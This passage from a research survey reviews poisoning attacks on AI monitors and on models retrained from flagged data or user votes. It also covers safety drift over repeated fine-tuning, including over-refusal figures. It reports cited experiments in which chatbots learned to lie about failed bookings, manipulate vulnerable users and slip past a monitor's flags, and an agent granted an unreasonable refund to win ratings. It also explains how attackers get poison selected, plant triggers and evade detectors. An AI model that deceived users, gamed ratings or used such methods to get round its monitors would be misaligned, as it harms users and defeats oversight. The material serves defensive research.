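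Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, found a way to make the classifier uncertain about the attacker's examples every time. They studied a common arrangement for small datasets, in which a large published network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a small classifier learns to sort the features into categories. The attacker knows the published network, but not the small classifier or the method that selects images for labelling.

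The attacker alters pictures from ten classes, such as birds, horses and dogs, too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the network produces nearly identical features for all of them. Annotators still label the pictures correctly, so the classifier receives almost the same features with ten different labels. It becomes highly uncertain about these pictures, and the active learner therefore selects more of them for labeling.

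In the main test, Müller and Böttinger added 500 poisoned images to a pool containing eight times as many clean ones. They trained the classifier on 20 clean images and let it choose 500 more for labelling. It chose all 500 poisoned images, whereas random selection would have picked about 12.6% of them. Its accuracy was 35%, compared with 86% without the attack. On CIFAR-10, another standard set of small images, random selection would have picked 1.3% of the poisoned images, but the classifier again chose all of them, and accuracy fell from 43% to 27%. Selection raised the poisoned share from about one hundredth of the pool to nearly all of the labelled data, the kind of concentration the selection formula predicts.

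Some of this loss may come from wasted labelling, since the learner used its whole labelling budget on the attacker's images and learned almost nothing from clean ones. The result also depends on the classifier. When the classifier had two layers instead of one, the learner chose 86% of the poisoned images in the main test, and accuracy fell only from 84% to 70%.

This setup resembles the linear probe that scored the cleaning-leaflet conversation, which also learns from features that another model produces. An outsider would find it hard to repeat the attack on the probe, because companies rarely publish the inner workings of the models they serve, and changes to a sentence are easier to notice than changes to a few pixels. The attack also stopped working when Müller and Böttinger retrained the underlying network together with the classifier.

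In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used selection to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour only when an input contains it. Their attacker takes pictures from one category, such as ships, adds a faint wave pattern and adjusts each picture until the current model is very unsure about it. Annotators correctly label the pictures as ships. The model learns to associate the pattern with ships and then tends to classify other pictures containing the pattern as ships too.

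In one test on CIFAR-10, poisoned images made up 0.5% of the unlabelled pool. Over ten rounds of labelling and retraining, the learner selected 10% of the pool. The researchers compared random selection with three rules for picking the images the model was least certain about: highest entropy, lowest probability for the most likely category ("least confidence"), and smallest gap in probability between the two most likely categories ("margin").

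| Selection rule | Poisoned pictures chosen | Pictures with the trigger that the model misclassified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 48.2% |

The entropy rule raised the share of poisoned pictures from 0.5% of the pool to about 4.5% of the labelled data, a ninefold increase. Because the learner labels a tenth of the pool, no rule could have raised that share more than tenfold. A monitor that flags one message in a thousand could raise the share of poisoned messages by a much larger factor.

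The backdoored model did as well on ordinary pictures as a clean one, so a reference test set without the trigger would not have revealed the backdoor. In the most favourable set-up, the trigger worked 94% of the time. In one comparison, another type of trigger worked only about 10% of the time, even when the researchers forced every poisoned picture into the training set.

The attack's main weakness is that it needs full access to the current model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the pictures on a different model, even one that differed only in its random starting values, the learner chose them no more often than random selection would have. The learner also rarely chose pictures in later rounds if it had not chosen them in the first, probably because the first round of training had changed what the model was uncertain about.

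An attacker can get messages flagged without knowing anything about the model, so the need for access to the model is less of an obstacle when a company retrains on flagged messages than these experiments suggest. It is still an obstacle if the company labels only the most uncertain of those messages.

### When more poison works less well

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that selection can also work against an attacker who targets malware detectors. Their set-up is unusually close to a monitor's retraining loop. One model classifies programs as harmless or malicious. A second model, the drift detector, looks for programs unlike those in the training data. Analysts inspect the 500 most unusual programs, block any malware among them and retrain both models on the unusual samples.

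The attacker knows a random 10% of the original training data and builds a substitute model from it. The attacker uses the substitute to work out a set of extra features, adds them to harmless programs and uploads the programs to platforms where security companies collect samples. The analysts correctly label the programs harmless. Later, the attacker adds the same features to malware. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the drift detector does not rank it in the top 500.

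More poisoned programs usually help an attacker who only has to fool a classifier, but they could lower the attacker's success when a drift detector had to be fooled too. The researchers found this pattern in both of their datasets, one of Windows programs and one of Android apps, after averaging the results over 30 runs. They attribute it to how the drift detector compresses every program into a small space and must be able to reconstruct it afterwards. As poisoned programs accumulate, the region for ordinary harmless software gets too crowded, so the detector moves programs with the attacker's features further out. Malware with those features then looks unusual, and analysts inspect it.

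The attacker also needs the detector to treat the harmless programs as unusual enough to enter the training set, but the later malware as ordinary. Someone who poisons a monitor to let attacks through faces a similar conflict, since the monitor must flag the planted messages but not the later ones. An attacker who only wants the monitor to block harmless messages does not face this conflict.

The result depends on the detector compressing and reconstructing its inputs, which many monitors do not do. Yang and colleagues also simplified retraining: they added only the attacker's samples to the original data, without the genuine new programs a real company would collect. Adding more poisoned samples will not always backfire on the attacker, but a company cannot assume that damage grows steadily with the attacker's share of the data.

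### Poison that nobody flags

Training a monitor requires examples of harmless traffic as well as attacks. Peng and colleagues took their harmless examples from a public collection of chats, but a company might use its own unflagged traffic and assume that it is harmless. An attacker can then poison the training set with inputs that the monitor doesn't flag.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tests a poisoning attack on a detector for unusual traffic on Abilene, an American research network. The detector learns the main patterns in one week's traffic between the network's 12 hubs and raises an alarm the following week if traffic departs from them. The attacker controls one hub and plans to use it for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. During the training week, the attacker sends varying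 amounts of junk traffic along the route the flood will take. The detector learns that large swings on this route are normal, so it is less likely to detect the flood.

With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker increased average traffic on the route's links by 4%, the miss rate doubled, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. To use the more effective type of junk traffic, the attacker had to know how busy the hub was at each moment, which someone who controls the hub could easily find out.

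Adding traffic gradually helped the attacker more than adding a large volume. In a slow version, which the researchers named "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, a total of only about 16% if the increases compound, and then had a 50% chance of escaping detection. This works because the detector is retrained repeatedly, so each week's junk becomes part of what it treats as normal before the next increase arrives.

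In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) found that moderate amounts of poisoned data also upset the detector's balance between false positives and false negatives. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), however, reported that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems were robust to poisoning when engineers kept retraining them on new data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studied a simpler detector, which measures how far each new observation lies from an average, and proved that poisoning works well if the attacker faces no constraints. Limits on how much traffic the attacker controls and how many false alarms the detector may raise can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

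A web firewall can be much more fragile. *WAPP* (September 2026) studies firewalls that learn from live traffic what kinds of input each field on a website should accept. It assumes that the existing firewall blocks some malicious requests, which keeps them out of the training data. Only malicious requests that the website accepts without raising a flag can poison the new rules.

The researchers trained a rule for the username field of a test website on 990 harmless requests, then tested it with ten attacks. Without poison, the rule blocked all ten. With 0.2% poison, or about two malicious requests, it let through 17% of the attacks on average. This rose to 50% with 0.5% poison, or about five requests, and 100% with 1%. The basic version of the learner probably failed so easily because it accepted any punctuation it had seen in training, however rarely. A few malicious requests were enough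 to make their special characters look normal.

The poisoned rule did not block any of the legitimate usernames in the test, so it would have given users no reason to complain. Even without poison, a free-text comment field let through three of the ten attacks because ordinary comments contain much of the same punctuation. A stricter version of the learner withstood the poison, but it blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames.

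These percentages come from one small field and ten attacks, so they are weak evidence about language-model monitors, which do not follow lists of permitted characters. But they show how little unflagged poison it takes to corrupt a learner that treats anything it has seen as acceptable. A chatbot company that fills the harmless half of its training set from unflagged traffic also assumes that its monitor missed very little.

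### What one user's votes can change

An attacker who tries to poison the served model through user ratings chooses the prompt and the vote but cannot write the answer that the company trains on. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether this restriction protects the model.

The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it produces the false one. In one experiment, the false statement was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The researchers mixed 200 such votes with 1,800 ordinary ratings from a public dataset and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on all 2,000. They trained it with KTO, which makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely.

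They then asked the model to choose between the true and the false statement about wags, without mentioning the random choice. It chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?" The attack clearly overcame the model's tendency to choose the true statement. But random guessing between the two options would give about the same result as 51%, so the simpler attack may have left the model uncertain about wags without teaching it that they exist.

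False financial news had a larger effect in the same kind of test. The model's rate of choosing invented headlines, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, rose from 34% to about 81%. The high starting rate suggests the model already knew little about the subject. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

Free answers were much harder to change. When the attacker supplied 10% to 40% of 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, the model went back to its original answer when the researchers simply asked what a wag was. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the answers contained the false claim.

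Insecure code was the important exception. The researchers rewarded the model for writing code that skips the check of a website's security certificate, which leaves users open to interception. With only 200 poisoned votes out of 2,000, the model skipped the check in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so the votes only had to shift it toward the insecure one. If this is right, votes are more dangerous when they reinforce bad behavior a model has already learned than when they introduce new facts.

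### Whether ordinary feedback dilutes the poison

One user's votes can affect a model even when ordinary votes far outnumber them. In the financial news experiment, with 100 poisoned votes and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share. They cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by Souly and colleagues, which reached a similar conclusion about poisoned training data for language models more generally.

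This seems to contradict the example of a model that learns an average, where the error depends on the attacker's share. The likely explanation is that the ordinary votes were about other subjects. Ten thousand ratings of recipes and essays don't train a model to change its answers about the S&P 500. Ratings of accurate financial answers might, but the experiment did not test this. The error probably depends on the attacker's share of the feedback on a particular subject, which may be large if few other users ask about it.

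The training method makes a large difference. DPO, another common method, learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The researchers repeated the wag experiment with DPO and reported an effect of 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in free answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but that seems too favorable, since the KTO figures were 51% and 65%.

Attackers who can write the answers themselves have also had mixed success with DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker supplied 10% of the answer pairs and tried to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack worked 30% of the time on a small Pythia model and 7% of the time on a larger Qwen model. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) offer a possible theoretical explanation in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They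 calculated how many answer pairs an attacker must add to give a model a chosen behaviour. The further that behaviour is from the original model's, the more strongly DPO tends to keep the model close to the original, compared with methods that first train a separate reward model. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the training process and can write any suitable answer pairs, so their numbers do not apply to a user who can only vote.

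### How long the effects last

The changes that Hillel and colleagues describe as persistent affect every later user of the model, not only the attacker's own conversation. But the researchers tested the models after one training run and did not retrain them on a later batch of ordinary feedback, so the experiment does not show whether the changes would survive the next round of retraining.

*DPOison-VL* (2026) comes a little closer to this question. It poisoned 8% of the answer pairs for a small model that reads both images and text, and the effect remained strong through five passes over the data. Because the poison stayed in the data throughout, the experiment shows that longer training alone does not remove the poison's effect. It does not show what happens when the poison stops arriving, which is what a company wants to know.

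Checks between rounds can also stop an attack from lasting. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (November 2026) studied an AI system that improves by rewriting its written rules in response to feedback. Poisoned feedback repeatedly produced rules containing the attacker's content, but none of them replaced the existing rules as long as the system tested each candidate on clean examples. When the attacker had also poisoned 5% or more of the test examples, the system adopted a bad rule and kept it. A company could therefore lose this protection if it builds its reference test set from the same flagged inputs as its training data.

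### How the experiments compare

The experiments differ so much in what they assume that their headline percentages are hard to compare directly.

| Study | What the attacker can do | Amount of poison | Labels | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Send email | 1% of messages, but most of the words | Correct | Real email, simulated retraining |
| Müller and Böttinger | Add images or sounds, knowing the feature network | About 1% to 13% of the unlabelled pool | Correct | Standard research datasets |
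| Zhi and colleagues | Add images, with full access to the model | 0.5% to 1% of the unlabelled pool | Correct | Standard research datasets, ten rounds |
| Yang and colleagues | Upload programs, knowing 10% of the training data | Varied | Correct | Real software, simulated retraining |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Control one network hub | 4% to 10% extra traffic on one route | None; the detector learns all traffic as normal | Real traffic, simulated attacks |
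| *WAPP* | Send requests that the firewall accepts | 0.2% to 10% of requests | None; accepted requests count as harmless | Test websites |
| Hillel and colleagues | Write prompts and vote | About 1% to 50% of votes | The attacker's own votes | Small open models, scripted votes |

The poisoning percentages in these experiments refer to different datasets. An attacker may need very little traffic to supply one per cent of a training set made up of flagged messages, as the selection formula shows. It would be far harder for one person to supply one per cent of all the votes on a popular chatbot, although the financial news experiment suggests that the attacker may not need that many.

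In the first four studies in the table, correct labels on every item would not have stopped the attack. Checking labels for mistakes is still worthwhile because wrong labels give an attacker another means of attack, but it does not catch correctly labelled examples that mislead the model. To catch those, a reviewer would also have to notice that an email is extremely long, or that many flagged conversations share an odd feature unrelated to harm.

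The attackers with the least access did some of the worst damage, but mostly to very simple models that count words or list permitted characters. The image attacks defeated more complex models but required inside knowledge and changes too small to see. Language models fall somewhere between these cases because they have no simple word list to corrupt but accept free text from anyone. The voting attack in *LLM Hypnosis* required no technical access.

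That experiment is less realistic in other ways. A script assembled the votes, and nobody filtered them before training. A company would probably notice 200 nearly identical prompts from one account, although an attacker could vary the wording and spread the votes over several accounts. The models had seven billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading chatbots have. When the researchers gave the random-choice instruction to GPT-5, a much stronger model, it produced the false statement 43% of the time. An attacker could therefore get suitable answers to vote on from a stronger model, but the researchers could not test how training on those votes would affect it.

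Peng and colleagues proposed retraining a language-model monitor on the jailbreaks it encounters, but none of the studies in the table did this. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a jailbreak classifier retrained on observed attacks and found that when about 1% of the training set was poison, the classifier made severe errors, both false positives and false negatives.

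## Experiments on how safety behaviour shifts across retraining rounds

Fine-tuning a finished model on new examples can change how it behaves in situations those examples don't cover. Since 2024, several research groups have measured how safety behaviour drifts over repeated rounds of fine-tuning, in served models and in monitors. Very few trained on data that a monitor or a user had flagged. Most used ordinary tasks or simulated users, so applying their results to flagged data takes some judgement.

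### What to measure

Researchers usually check whether a model still refuses harmful requests by calculating its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, calculated it on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and had another model judge the answers. The attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. One coding agent, described below, ended up refusing 54.4% of harmful requests and carrying out 20.6%. It neither refused nor successfully carried out the other 25%.

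Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts, such as the request for a cleaning leaflet. The rate depends heavily on which set the researchers choose. Before any fine-tuning, the small open model Llama-3-8B refused 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but 72.4% of those in the hard part of another set, OR-Bench. A change in the rate on the same set is therefore more informative than the rate itself.

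No standard measure exists for how a model behaves on topics missing from the new data. Researchers usually rerun older benchmarks, or leave one topic out of training and test the model on it afterwards. Both methods cover only topics that researchers thought to test.

A company needs all of these measures at once, because a model could reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, or avoid over-refusal entirely by answering everything.

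### What flagged data could teach

Flagged conversations contain a lot of harmful-looking text, so training the deployed model to refuse nearly all of them could make it over-refuse. The same conversations could reduce over-refusal if reviewers picked out the false positives and wrote helpful answers to them.

The monitor may also have flagged a conversation because it contains a bad answer. Training the model to imitate the whole transcript would then teach it to comply with the request. To avoid this, the company has to remove the answer, replace it or mark it as an example of what not to do.

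Flags also over-represent recent attacks, so a model trained mainly on recent flags may get worse at resisting older ones. A few people who enjoy testing a chatbot's limits can also produce a large share of the flags. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, limits how many examples any one source can contribute to its sample of live traffic, partly to keep one person from dominating it.

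### Served models: harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, succeeded more often after fine-tuning on maths problems, sentences labelled by sentiment or code, and more often still when the researchers mixed in harmful examples. Filtering the data is only a partial remedy because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, harmless examples that weaken safety contain nothing for a toxicity filter to catch.

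Where those experiments fine-tuned a model once, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did so three times in a row, on 5,000 examples each of code completion, German-language summarisation and science questions. They tried all six possible orders on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and every order ended with a higher attack success rate than the original model's. On average, the rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. It rose much less for Gemma-2-9B, a newer model, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

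The order of the tasks made a big difference. When the science questions came first, they raised Llama's attack success rate only to 10.4%. When they came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. A company that tests a batch of training data on one version of its model therefore can't assume that the batch will have a similar effect on a later version. The rate also rose when the task stayed the same. Training on three successive portions of the code data raised it by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

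Some rounds reversed part of the damage. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the final round, still above its starting level.

Over-refusal fell at the same time. Llama's refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 72.4% to 12.3%, and Mistral's fell from 13.0% to 4.0%. A company that judged its model by complaints about needless refusals would have seen steady improvement.

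### Served models: adding refusals can overshoot

An obvious remedy is to add safety examples to each round. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed the same 500 examples into every batch of 5,000. Of these, 350 were harmful requests followed by refusals, and 150 were harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, followed by helpful answers. They compared this with distillation, which uses the same 500 examples but trains the model to match the original model's next-token probabilities. The results below are averages over three of the six orders, with over-refusal measured on the hard OR-Bench prompts.

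| Version | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| After three tasks | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With safety examples | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the safety examples almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless prompts. Llama already refused so many of the hard prompts that there was little room for an increase, but its over-refusal on the easier XSTest rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Over-refusal increased even though nearly a third of the added examples showed the model helping with suspicious-looking requests. In tests on Mistral with the combined method and two task orders, over-refusal was 11 to 15 points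 lower and attack success 1 to 6 points higher when the training set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

Flagged data could easily produce a worse balance than either mixture. If reviewers discard false positives instead of keeping them and pairing them with helpful answers, the safety examples will all be refusals.

Distillation kept both rates near their starting points, so it also preserved the original models' flaws. Mistral still answered about half of all harmful requests, and Llama still tended to refuse harmless ones. The models' scores on code, summaries and science questions barely differed between the methods, so an engineer who checked only those scores would have missed that one version of Mistral refused many times more harmless requests than another.

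The researchers also could not detect the drift from the model's internal state. They compared the model's internal numbers for harmful and harmless prompts, and took the average difference as its "refusal direction". In Mistral, this direction rotated by almost the same amount with or without the added safety examples, yet attack success was 1.0% with them and 69.6% without them. A company would therefore have to test the model's answers to detect the drift.

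### Models and agents that learn from their own work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. They ran it for 200 steps on two small models and tested safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers on HarmBench trended clearly downward, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

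Other agents learn without changes to the model's weights. They write notes about past tasks and read the relevant ones before starting a new task. This creates a loop similar to retraining, and researchers can run it for many more rounds.

Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, collect lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

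*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) reports the same effect in seven models. After agents had taken notes on harmless web tasks, the attack success rate on one set of harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model also became less safe in household simulations. Most of the increase came early, and none of the models recovered. The notes described how to complete tasks but rarely when to decline them.

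To check whether a longer prompt alone could have caused the change, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with the notes, so the content of the notes was evidently responsible.

In another version of the experiment, which is more relevant to flagged data, the researchers mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' work and controlled what the agents recorded about them. When the notes showed the agent carrying out the harmful tasks, attack success kept rising. When the notes showed refusals, alone or alongside the harmful executions, attack success rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. The effect of a flagged request on behaviour can therefore depend on which response the company keeps with it.

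Experience can also weaken behaviour other than refusal. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a coding tool for maths. They then gave it up to five rounds of easy problems, which it could solve more efficiently without the tool, and kept its results in the prompt. On hard problems, where the tool helps, tool use fell from 59% to 29% in a version trained with DPO and from 57% to 17% in a version trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on those problems dropped by about 14 percentage points in both, compared with less than 5 points in the version trained with neither method. The model's recent experience contained only easy problems, much as a batch of flagged data may contain only one month's attacks.

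Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, and the agent behaved well until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. The test used only ten queries, so the result is closer to an anecdote than an estimate of how often this happens, but it shows that one well-rated mistake can have a large effect on a system that learns continuously.

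Despite these risks, there are good reasons to train models on data from their own deployment. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a small model more than doubled its planning performance after five generations of training on its own valid solutions. The paper also warns that selecting outputs based on users' behaviour acts as a hidden reward, which could conflict with safety training.

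### Served models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on user feedback can change a model when nobody is trying to poison it. In each round, Llama-3-8B talked to simulated users, who gave some answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with KTO, the method used in *LLM Hypnosis*, then repeated the process with the new model.

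Some simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging drug use or violence. Others asked it to book a ticket, couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and gave poor ratings if the chatbot admitted the failure. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour and to lie about the bookings. Similar changes appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

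The next experiment made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only a small share of vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this share was 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from background information in the conversation and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character, the model gave different advice. At a 2% share, a random check of 50 conversations would include, on average, one with a vulnerable user.

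Standard tests did little to reveal the harmful behaviour. Scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often didn't change after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they were no different from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety data to each round improved the scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training set.

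Williams and colleagues also used a monitor, GPT-4o-mini, to choose the training data, in one of the few experiments on a served model that involve flags. They either dropped the conversations it flagged as harmful or trained the model against them. Both approaches often reduced the harm, but neither was reliably better. In the booking task, the model trained on filtered data stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip, which the monitor was worse at recognising. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model penalised for what a monitor flags can continue the behaviour without being flagged.

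All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them easy to manipulate. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but it does not measure how many real users would give them.

Later studies with people make the result more plausible. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o gave advice while pursuing a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. Although GPT-4o was assigned its objective rather than learning it from ratings, the experiment confirms that approval is a poor test for manipulation. The paper also summarises a study of 10,101 participants in which the frequency of a model's manipulation attempts did not reliably predict their success.

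The risk appears milder in real chat logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for praise and complaints in two large public collections of conversations. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Training on that praise would reward successful jailbreaks. But refusals made up less than 3% of the answers they sampled and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Complaints about refusals are therefore probably too rare in such logs to train a model out of refusing, unless a company singles them out.

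Liu and colleagues also tested whether user complaints identify useful training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to 20,000 prompts where users had been dissatisfied, then trained two small models on those answers. On a benchmark of difficult real requests, this worked no better than using 20,000 random prompts, and in one case it was clearly worse. The experiment tests selecting data by user flags fairly directly, but it measured the quality of answers, not their safety.

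### Retrained monitors

Retraining has gone better for monitors, at least in the best-documented case. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of retraining a monitor sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The data for each round started from a type of attack or harmful content that the live monitor had let through, rather than from inputs it had flagged. Customers, the company's own testers and published research revealed many of these misses, and software also searched live traffic for clusters of unfamiliar messages.

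Staff confirmed each threat and collected at least 30 examples. Language models then wrote about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless. Each round trained a fresh copy of the same base model on all the examples kept up to then, so errors in one version's weights did not carry over to the next.

Ming and colleagues report results as F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the monitor catches most harmful messages and rarely flags harmless ones. On the type of misinformation added in the second round, F1 rose from 21.6 in the original version to 99.0. Across six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than the original. On a benchmark from OpenAI, F1 fell by 4 points in the intermediate round that added gambling, then recovered most of the loss in the next round.

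In the role-play round, retraining reduced the share of harmless role-play messages that the monitor blocked in the company's test from 67% to 1.7%. Retraining on balanced examples can therefore make a monitor less likely to block messages in a format that attackers also use.

Choosing the examples badly undid much of this benefit. The researchers marked an example as hard if the old monitor misjudged it at least once in eight attempts or was unsure of its answer, which is similar to how active learning selects data. For gambling, where the old monitor missed most of the harmful messages, they compared several training sets:

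| Examples used | Number | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard ones only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Hard ones, with easy ones kept at a higher rate if harmful | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| Hard ones, with easy ones kept at a higher rate if harmless | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

The monitor trained only on hard examples blocked over four times as many harmless messages as the one trained on everything. A smaller training set can't be the whole explanation, because the set of 2,740 examples gave far fewer false positives than the set of 2,980. The hard examples were mostly harmful, and training required enough plainly harmless ones to balance them. Flagged data are likely to lack plainly harmless examples too, since they leave out the messages the monitor confidently classified as harmless.

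The monitor could still get worse on topics missing from its training data. In the role-play round, an extra stage of reinforcement learning improved F1 on all five topics the monitor had been trained on, but F1 fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on attacks disguised as mathematical notation, which were not yet in the training data. Adding those attacks in the next round solved the problem, but the company knew to look for it only because it later discovered the attacks.

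*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) comes closer to retraining on flags. A detector picks out prompts that look unfamiliar, and the monitor trains on them. After the last update, the monitor's median F1 on familiar prompts was still 85%, the highest of the monitors tested, so it had apparently forgotten little. When Ming and colleagues compared AdaptiveGuard with their own system, its detector never flagged two kinds of misinformation that looked like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted. Its F1 on one of them was 18.8. Although this was a test of a rival system, the failure is what one would expect from selective labels.

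A company can sometimes correct a monitor's mistakes without retraining it. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) add a small layer that estimates when the monitor is wrong and reverses those decisions. They simulated 100 cases in which a new kind of harmful content entered the traffic. In 79 of them, updating only this layer on freshly labelled messages kept both missed harm and over-blocking within set limits of their earlier levels. Each case tested a single repair, so the experiment does not show the effect of repeated repairs.

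### How small losses add up

Suppose a company releases a new model whenever it keeps at least 99% of the previous version's correct refusals. If every release loses the full 1%, the share remaining after 20 releases is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A model that began by refusing 990 of 1,000 harmful requests would end up refusing about 810, even though every release passed its check.

One per cent is small compared with the losses in the experiments. Llama's average attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5% in three rounds, so the share of requests it handled safely shrank by about 11% per round. The calculation assumes that the drift always goes in the same direction and that nobody corrects it. Real losses would be less regular, and some releases would probably win back part of what others lost, as happened with Mistral.

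Losses of 1% are also hard to detect. On the 240 HarmBench prompts that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, a 1% loss would mean two or three more failures, which could easily be chance. *Enmo Safety* (2026) shows that a single case can decide the result of a smaller test. Its system improves a model's written instructions over several rounds without retraining the model, and rejects any change that makes unsafe behaviour more common. Over seven rounds, needless refusals fell from 33.3% to 26.7% with no increase in unsafe behaviour. But the unsafe rate of 1.1% was one case out of 90. When a technical error removed one test case, the system initially rejected a good change because one failure in 89 is a higher rate than one in 90.

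Sangfor's release rule allowed small losses to accumulate, as in the calculation. A new monitor could go live if its F1 on each earlier threat was no more than 5 points below the previous version's, so six releases could have lost 30 points without breaking the rule. The actual losses were much smaller. F1 on attacks written in classical Chinese, the first threat the company added, fell only from 96.7 in the first retrained version to 96.2 in the sixth, probably because every round trained on the old examples again.

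## Feedback loops in recommender, fraud and hospital data

Film sites, card companies and hospitals use models that influence the data they are later retrained on. Researchers have studied these loops with large sets of real records, but they usually had to simulate the retraining, since few outsiders can experiment on a working system. Whether their findings apply to AI monitors depends largely on what the labels mean and who supplies them.

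### Recommenders that learn from their own suggestions

A recommender picks films, products or news stories for each user, records what the user clicks and trains on those clicks. Users can click only on items they are shown, so the clicks reflect the system's earlier choices as well as the users' tastes.

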